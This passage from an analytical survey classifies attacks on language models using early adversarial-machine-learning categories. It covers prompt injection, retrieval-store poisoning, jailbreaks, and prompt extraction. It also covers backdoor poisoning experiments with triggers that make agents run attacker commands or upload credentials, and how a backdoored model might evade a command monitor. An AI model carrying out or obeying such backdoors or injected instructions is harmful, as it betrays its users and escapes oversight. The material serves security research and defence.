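If the input is the pair (q, S), the attacker has altered part of the input and left g unchanged, so the attack is exploratory. This reading follows the wording of the early definitions, which refer to training data. It also reflects a practical difference, since an operator who finds the planted document can delete it and restore the old behaviour, whereas a poisoned classifier usually needs retraining. Vassilev and colleagues in effect adopt this reading, since they mention "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection and not under the poisoning of training data.

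If the input is the question alone, the rule that turns questions into answers is f(q) = g(q, S). An attacker who adds to S changes this rule, so the attack is causative. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new message the label of the most similar stored one, supports this reading. Its training consists of storing examples, so adding bad examples to its store is poisoning. The 2006 warning by Barreno and colleagues about learners that update continuously also applies to an agent that saves notes from its conversations, even if nobody calls this training.

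The causative reading is more useful for predicting damage. A poisoned document store, like a poisoned spam filter, affects other users, possibly long after the attacker has left. The causative reading also suggests defences, such as recording where each document came from and testing the system before and after adding it. But RONI missed most focused-attack messages, and a similar test might well miss a document written for a single question.

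The early limits on poisoning apply less well to prompt injection because they depend on the attacker's share of the training data. Suppose a system retrieves the five most relevant passages from a store of a million documents and adds them to each prompt. One planted document is a millionth of the store, but it may supply a fifth of the retrieved passages for the question it was written to match.

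### Attacks on availability without access to training

The exploratory availability class was nearly empty in 2010, probably in part because an attacker without control over training had little influence on other people's legitimate messages. Prompt injection removes this obstacle because the attacker writes some of the text that the model processes along with a user's benign request.

Vassilev and colleagues describe three ways to disrupt a service through planted text.

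- The text can set the model a time-consuming task to do before it answers the user.
- It can instruct the model not to use a certain tool, such as web search.
- It can make the model format its output so that later steps fail or the user receives nothing.

They present these as proofs of concept and give no success rates, so the examples show that such attacks are possible but not how much disruption they would cause in practice.

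The first method takes the attacker little effort because a short instruction can start a long task. Suppose an ordinary request takes two seconds of computing time and the planted task takes 200. If 50 users ask a model to read the same page, their requests use as much computing time as 5,000 ordinary ones. The system may eventually give the right answer, as with the hypothetical spammer who slows a filter with pictures, so the attack does not strictly meet the 2010 definition of "exploratory".

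An attack that provokes needless refusals would fit this class. Suppose somebody adds a sentence to a shared report, and a screening classifier mistakes the sentence for a dangerous request. When a colleague asks for a summary of the report, the system refuses. The refusal is a false positive because the colleague's request was harmless, and the attack is exploratory because nobody touched the training data. Planted text can cause refusals for one document or many, so the specificity axis has a clear meaning in this class too.

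Availability now usually includes resource use. In *FRAME*, a method for assessing the risks of attacks on machine learning systems, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) ask system owners how much harm increased resource consumption would do, and count the answer under availability. They count wrong outputs for particular inputs under integrity, so the false positive on the shared report could be an integrity violation in their scheme.

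### How NIST classifies these attacks

The table compares the early classes with the categories in NIST's 2025 edition.

| Attack | Attacker | Early class | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a chatbot | The user | Exploratory integrity, with the difficulties above | Misuse |
| Harmful prompt disguised from a screening classifier | The user | Exploratory integrity | Evasion, if the screen counts as a predictive system |
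| Planted text that redirects an agent | A third party | Exploratory integrity, if the model counts as a classifier of instructions | Integrity |
| Document planted in a retrieval store | A third party | Exploratory or causative integrity | Integrity, through indirect prompt injection |
| Planted text that leaks a user's files | A third party | Exploratory privacy, if the term covers more than training data | Privacy |
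| Planted text that starts a long task | A third party | Exploratory availability | Availability |

The misuse category avoids two difficulties with jailbreaks. It depends on the owner's restrictions, so nobody has to agree on which answers are harmful, and it doesn't require a victim inside the system. Vassilev and colleagues explain that they can classify ways of getting around restrictions without listing the harms developers want to prevent, because the same techniques often work for many kinds of misuse. However, the same prompt and answer may be misuse of one company's model and ordinary use of another's.

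A user can also write a prompt to misdirect an agent's tools, which Vassilev and colleagues class as an integrity violation, or to extract confidential text, which they class as a privacy compromise. That text can include a company's own prompt, which contains its instructions to the model and which it may regard as a trade secret. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small fixed set of queries was enough to extract more than 60% of such prompts for certain combinations of model and data set.

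In 2011, Huang and colleagues explained privacy violations mainly as leaks of information used in learning. But a company's instructions or a user's e-mail may never have been in the training set, because the model reads them only when somebody uses it. Differentially private training would not protect them, since its guarantee covers only the training records.

Misuse also includes attacks that change the model. If the developer has published the weights or sells further training as a service, a user can train the model to stop refusing requests. Vassilev and colleagues call this "fine-tuning circumvention" and group it with jailbreaks because the goal is the same. The two are opposites on the influence axis because the user who fine-tunes supplies training data and the jailbreaker does not.

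## Language model poisoning and backdoors under the early categories

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to get something into the training set. Similarly, an outsider can try to corrupt a spam filter by mailing spam to an organisation that retrains the filter on everything it receives. The Berkeley group would have called both attacks causative. Much of the research on language model poisoning concerns backdoors, in which an attacker plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

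### Planting a backdoor and setting it off

An attacker could publish many web pages that pair a rare string of characters with a command to download and run a program from his server. A model trained on these pages may learn to produce the command whenever the string appears in its prompt. Nothing happens without the string, so the attacker still has to put it somewhere an agent will read it, such as another web page.

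In the 2011 version of the learning game, the attacker can use A_T to change the training data and A_E to change the inputs that arrive later. Huang and colleagues noted that a causative attacker can coordinate the two, although some attackers control only the training data. The red herring attack on Polygraph had already combined them, since the attacker added harmless features to the worm during training and then dropped them. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds the unusual feature to later inputs instead of dropping it.

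The influence axis classifies attacks only by whether the attacker affects training. The dictionary attack and a backdoor are therefore both "causative", even though a backdoor also requires the attacker to get the trigger into the trained model's input. A defender can therefore stop a backdoor either by finding the poisoned pages before training or by keeping the trigger out of that input.

The attacker doesn't always have to supply the trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used file paths containing the word "anthropic", which an employee of that company might well type in an ordinary request. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, used the date. Their agent worked normally until the system date reached 2026, and from then on it also uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. In both cases the attacker doesn't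 need A_E, and a defender cannot filter out the trigger without discarding legitimate inputs.

### How specific a backdoor is

A backdoor triggered by a single string affects any request that contains it, so the attack can be described as targeted or indiscriminate depending on which inputs are considered. It is targeted with respect to the prompts people ordinarily write, because those containing the string may be extremely rare or absent. But if the string switches off refusals, a user who knows it can add it to any forbidden request, which makes the attack indiscriminate for that user.

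Some triggers also cover many ordinary inputs. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, regardless of its words. The date trigger in *SilentCall* covers every request made in 2026. Placing a backdoor on the specificity axis therefore requires knowing how often its trigger occurs in normal use and who can add it.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of poisoned web text assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed number of poisoned documents instead. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models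 with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

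To measure the effect, they had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from those before it, as in gibberish. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

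The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A chart that Anthropic published shows an increase of about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest. The larger models were no harder to poison, even though the attacker controlled a far smaller share of their training data.

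In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The backdoor made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attacker needed.

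### Gibberish and the old axes

The gibberish attack is causative because the attacker writes part of the training data. The type of security violation is harder to classify because the model assigns no labels, so it makes no false positives or false negatives in the original sense. But a user who sends a harmless request and gets random characters has lost the service, so the attack is closer to an availability violation than an integrity violation. Anthropic calls it a denial-of-service attack and suggests that someone might put the trigger on websites to make models fail when they retrieve those pages.

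The 2006 definition requires so many errors that the whole system becomes unusable, so the attack would count only if the trigger appeared in very many prompts. The 2010 definition fits better because it covers blocking a single legitimate message.

With a different planted behaviour, the same method produces a different violation.

| Experiment | Trigger | Who supplies the trigger | Effect | Early class |
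|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training on web text | A rare string | An attacker, for instance on a web page | Gibberish | Causative availability |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Three Latin words | A user who knows them | Answers to harmful requests | Causative integrity |
| Hu and colleagues | A path containing "anthropic" | The victim, in an ordinary request | Running the attacker's program | Causative integrity |
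| Pallakonda and colleagues | A date in 2026 | The computer's clock | Uploading the user's credentials | Integrity and privacy, but the attacker is the model's publisher |

### Shares and counts

Early researchers mostly measured an attacker's strength as a share of the data. Kearns and Li's limit on malicious errors and Kloft and Laskov's limit on moving the sphere detector are both shares. Barreno and colleagues asked what fraction of the training data an attacker controls. The 2006 calculation counts points instead, but its bound doubles when the clean data doubles. These results may seem wrong if a near-constant number of documents can poison a model of any size.

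Kearns and Li's theorems limit a different quantity, the overall error rate. If an attacker supplies 0.00016% of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error rate below about 1.6 per million inputs. With enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples will probably keep the rate below about 6.5 per million. The theorems concern yes-or-no rules, not generated text, so these figures only indicate the scale.

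A backdoor fits easily within that allowance. If ordinary inputs never contain the trigger, the backdoor doesn't raise the error rate on them. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a model that fails on every such input makes one additional error per million. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored model with the original on standard language tests and found no significant difference.

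The theorems also assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the genuine training examples. The attacker's second move breaks that assumption, because he can put the trigger into as many inputs as he likes. A guarantee about the overall error rate therefore doesn't protect a user whose prompt contains the trigger.

This explains why the results are compatible, but not why extra clean data fails to dilute the poison. SpamBayes illustrates the reason. In the earlier example, 100 messages from a business rival raised the raw spam score P of "invoice" from 0.05 to 0.70. With 100 times as much clean mail, the same 100 messages would have raised it only to about 0.07, because many genuine messages also contain the word. If the attacker instead sends 250 spam messages containing an invented word, no clean message contains that word, so its final score is (0.5 + 250)/(1 + 250), or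 about 0.998, whether the training set has ten thousand other messages or ten million.

The sphere detector is like the "invoice" case. Every clean point helps determine the centre, so an attacker needs more points when there are more clean ones.

A classifier also needs spare capacity to learn an additional rule while keeping the main one. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) defined memorisation capacity roughly as the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a class of rules can memorise on top of the correct rule. They proved that, under their conditions, a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is above zero for inputs carrying a possible trigger, and cannot succeed if it is zero. A filter with a separate weight for every word has such capacity for each word that ordinary mail never uses, and large language models presumably have a great deal of it.

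In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) studied why backdoors are so easy to plant, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. They asked how strong a trigger must be (for example, how visible a mark on a picture must be) when the attacker poisons a share π of one class. For a linear classifier, the required strength is proportional to 1/√π. If the model can also learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the required strength grows only as the fourth root of 1/π. Reducing the poisoned data to a hundredth then requires a trigger about 3 times as strong, compared with 10 times for the linear classifier. In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to π² when π is small.

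Seddik and Seddik call this consistent with the 2025 result, which seems fair, but it does not fully explain that result. With 20 times as much clean data and the same number of poisoned examples, their formula still requires a trigger about twice as strong, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout.

### What the number depends on

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. They tested only a few simple behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more data. Anthropic warned that the pattern might not hold for larger models, or for attacks such as planting flaws in program code, which earlier work had found more difficult. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the poisoned models learned only to produce gibberish, so the result does not prove that 250 documents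 could teach a frontier model to steal data.

In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when these made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. The number of clean examples varied only from 795 to 3,181, a much narrower range than in the 2025 study, but the result is consistent with that study's.

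The share of poisoned examples still mattered for keeping the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. The model apparently needs enough clean examples to learn when not to misbehave.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a stronger version of this effect. A small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to plant a backdoor by itself, but succeeded when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples led the model to associate the bad behaviour with the trigger rather than with some other feature of the poisoned examples. Clean data can therefore help the attacker, which a limit based on dilution does not account for. The finding also poses a problem for defences that judge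 training examples one at a time, as RONI did.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies a lot. In *MetaBackdoor*, 90 were enough for an average success rate of 91%. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents, 0.1% of their training data, to make an agent run the attacker's command. With a rare string as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 20% of prompts in one run. When they reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study, it worked on only 1.4%. The results with less poison come from single runs. Every model was also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. It does suggest that "near-constant" means only that the number changes little with the size of the training set, and that different behaviours require different numbers.

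The attacker must also get the documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of surviving collection and filtering. To get 250 documents through at that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 192,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues considered feasible with automated commenting. Document counts can also understate an attacker's effort or means. Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of placing one page could make it longer, as the senders of dictionary attacks did when they packed a whole word list into each message.

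### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After the initial training on web text, developers train a model further on data that they mostly choose themselves. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family and then gave it standard safety training. The backdoors persisted, especially in larger models. Because the backdoors were added after the initial training, the experiment did not show whether poisoned web text would also produce lasting backdoors.

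The first studies of whether backdoors survive later training had conflicting results. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a gibberish backdoor planted in web text survived, but that backdoors for answering harmful requests mostly did not. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during initial training also did not survive, and additional clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor.

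Hu and colleagues have since shown that the form of the poisoned text can determine whether a backdoor survives later training. Some of their poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. Others stated this rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. The researchers then trained the models on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and command-line tasks, all without poison. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the file-path backdoor still worked on 92.7% of prompts when the documents had stated the rule, but on 3.2% when they had only imitated conversations.

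They suggest that later training replaces a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than it corrects a false belief. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so an agent that did so 8% of the time would score about 93%. Still, unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned ones almost never did without the trigger.

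The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Frontier models are far larger, and nobody has shown whether the trend continues at their size. On tests of general ability, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on average and the clean model scored 58.3%, so these tests would not have revealed the backdoor. RONI missed most focused-attack messages for a similar reason.

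### Attacks that bypass the training data

The 2010 definition of a causative attack requires control over training data. Some attacks that influence what a model learns, or replace what it has learned, fit this definition poorly or not at all.

Poisoning human feedback is a borderline case. Developers often ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict these preferences, and use its scores to train the first. Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the preference data. Their attack is clearly causative against the second model, which learns from that data. But it affects the language model only through the second model's scores, and the early game has a single learner, so it doesn't cover attacks that pass from one model to another.

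An attacker who tampers with the weights needs no access to anyone's training set. In *SilentCall*, the attacker trains a model on poisoned data and publishes it for others to download, so the victim never sees the data or trains anything. The attacker could also edit the weights directly, without any data. In the game described by the early frameworks, the defender moves first by choosing the learning algorithm, but here the attacker makes that choice too. Those frameworks also assume that the attacker is outside the model, so they have no category for a model that itself acts against its users.

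A fine-tuning service can cause similar problems. Even if a customer sends in clean data, a dishonest or compromised operator could add examples or change the training program. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, a 2026 paper, describes a related attack on people who fine-tune a model on their own computers. The attacker hides a backdoor in the code that comes with the model to steal secrets from the victim's data. This is a privacy violation carried out by changing the learner, while the victim still chooses the training data.

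Someone who only downloads a model cannot inspect its training data, but can watch what it does. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that checks all of an agent's commands before they run. A small classifier flagged every malicious upload, along with 16.35% of the legitimate commands. A language model then reviewed the most suspicious cases in context, which reduced the false positive rate to 1.73% without missing a malicious upload. Nelson's earlier virus detector used two stages in a similar way.

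All the malicious commands in this test were identical, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor recognised one command in many contexts. An attacker who knows about the monitor could train his model to use a less conspicuous command. That would be an ordinary exploratory integrity attack on the monitor, even though the model carrying it out was compromised in training.
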